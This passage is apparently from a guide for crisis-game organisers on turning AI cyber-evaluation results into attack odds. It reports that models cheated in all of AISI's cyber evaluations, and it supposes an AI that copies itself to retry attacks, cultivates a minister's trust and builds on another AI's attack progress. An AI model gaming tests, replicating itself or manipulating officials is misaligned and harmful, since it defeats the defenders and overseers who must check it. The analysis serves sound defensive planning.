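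The table also shows that an outdated success rate is more misleading for a longer plan. If a plan needs three hard actions in a row and their chances are independent, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of working at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate (0.17³) and about a 6 per cent chance at GPT-6 Astra's (0.39³). The chance of each action succeeding has a little more than doubled, but the plan is 12 times as likely to succeed.

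An adjudicator has to know how many attempts a success rate covers. If attempts are independent and each has a 39 per cent chance of success, an AI that can try three times succeeds at least once about 77 per cent of the time. An AI that can make many copies of itself may try far more often, unless the first failure alerts the defenders. Computing power also matters. AISI found that letting models use more of it during a test changes both their measured ability and how fast AI seems to be improving.

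Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do the same about one time in 20. Likewise, the zeros in the last row of the table are weak evidence that an elite attack is impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every run on AISI's hardest network, and that was no guide to how its successor would do.

A model may also succeed at a test in a way the testers didn't intend. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. An adjudicator estimating the odds of a particular attack should leave out runs in which the model got its result another way. Those runs may still be informative for the crisis game as a whole, because a real AI could also ignore the route everyone expected it to take.

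### Opponents who respond and systems nobody has built

The largest gap in these measurements is the lack of active defenders. AISI said its earlier networks had none, and no penalty for setting off alerts, and nobody was defending the hardest network either. In a crisis game, the officials are the defenders, and they can disconnect machines, change passwords or call in experts as soon as they notice something. An adjudicator who gives the AI the 100 per cent success rate from an undefended network would make it too strong. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that future tests should include active defenders, which would make the results much more useful to game designers.

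The same researchers saw one model save time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. Success rates for models working alone don't measure this benefit. If a crisis game includes several AIs, a failed attack by one may make the next one's attack easier.

Measured rates also help little with plans that last for months. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took less than a day and had one clear objective. An AI in a crisis game may spend weeks gaining a minister's trust, change its plan when a rival government intervenes, and give up one goal to protect another. Multiplying the chances that each action succeeds doesn't give the chance that the whole campaign succeeds, because the officials' response to each action changes what the AI should do next.

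All the figures describe existing models, though organisers who set a game in the future could try to extrapolate. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the length would grow about 2.8-fold at the slower rate and about 5.9-fold at the faster one. Newer models then exceeded the earlier projections.

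An organiser could run the game once with each figure and see whether the officials' decisions remain sound in both runs. Converting task length into the odds of a particular attack would still require guesswork. An adjudicator in the summer would have had only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's hardest network to extrapolate from.
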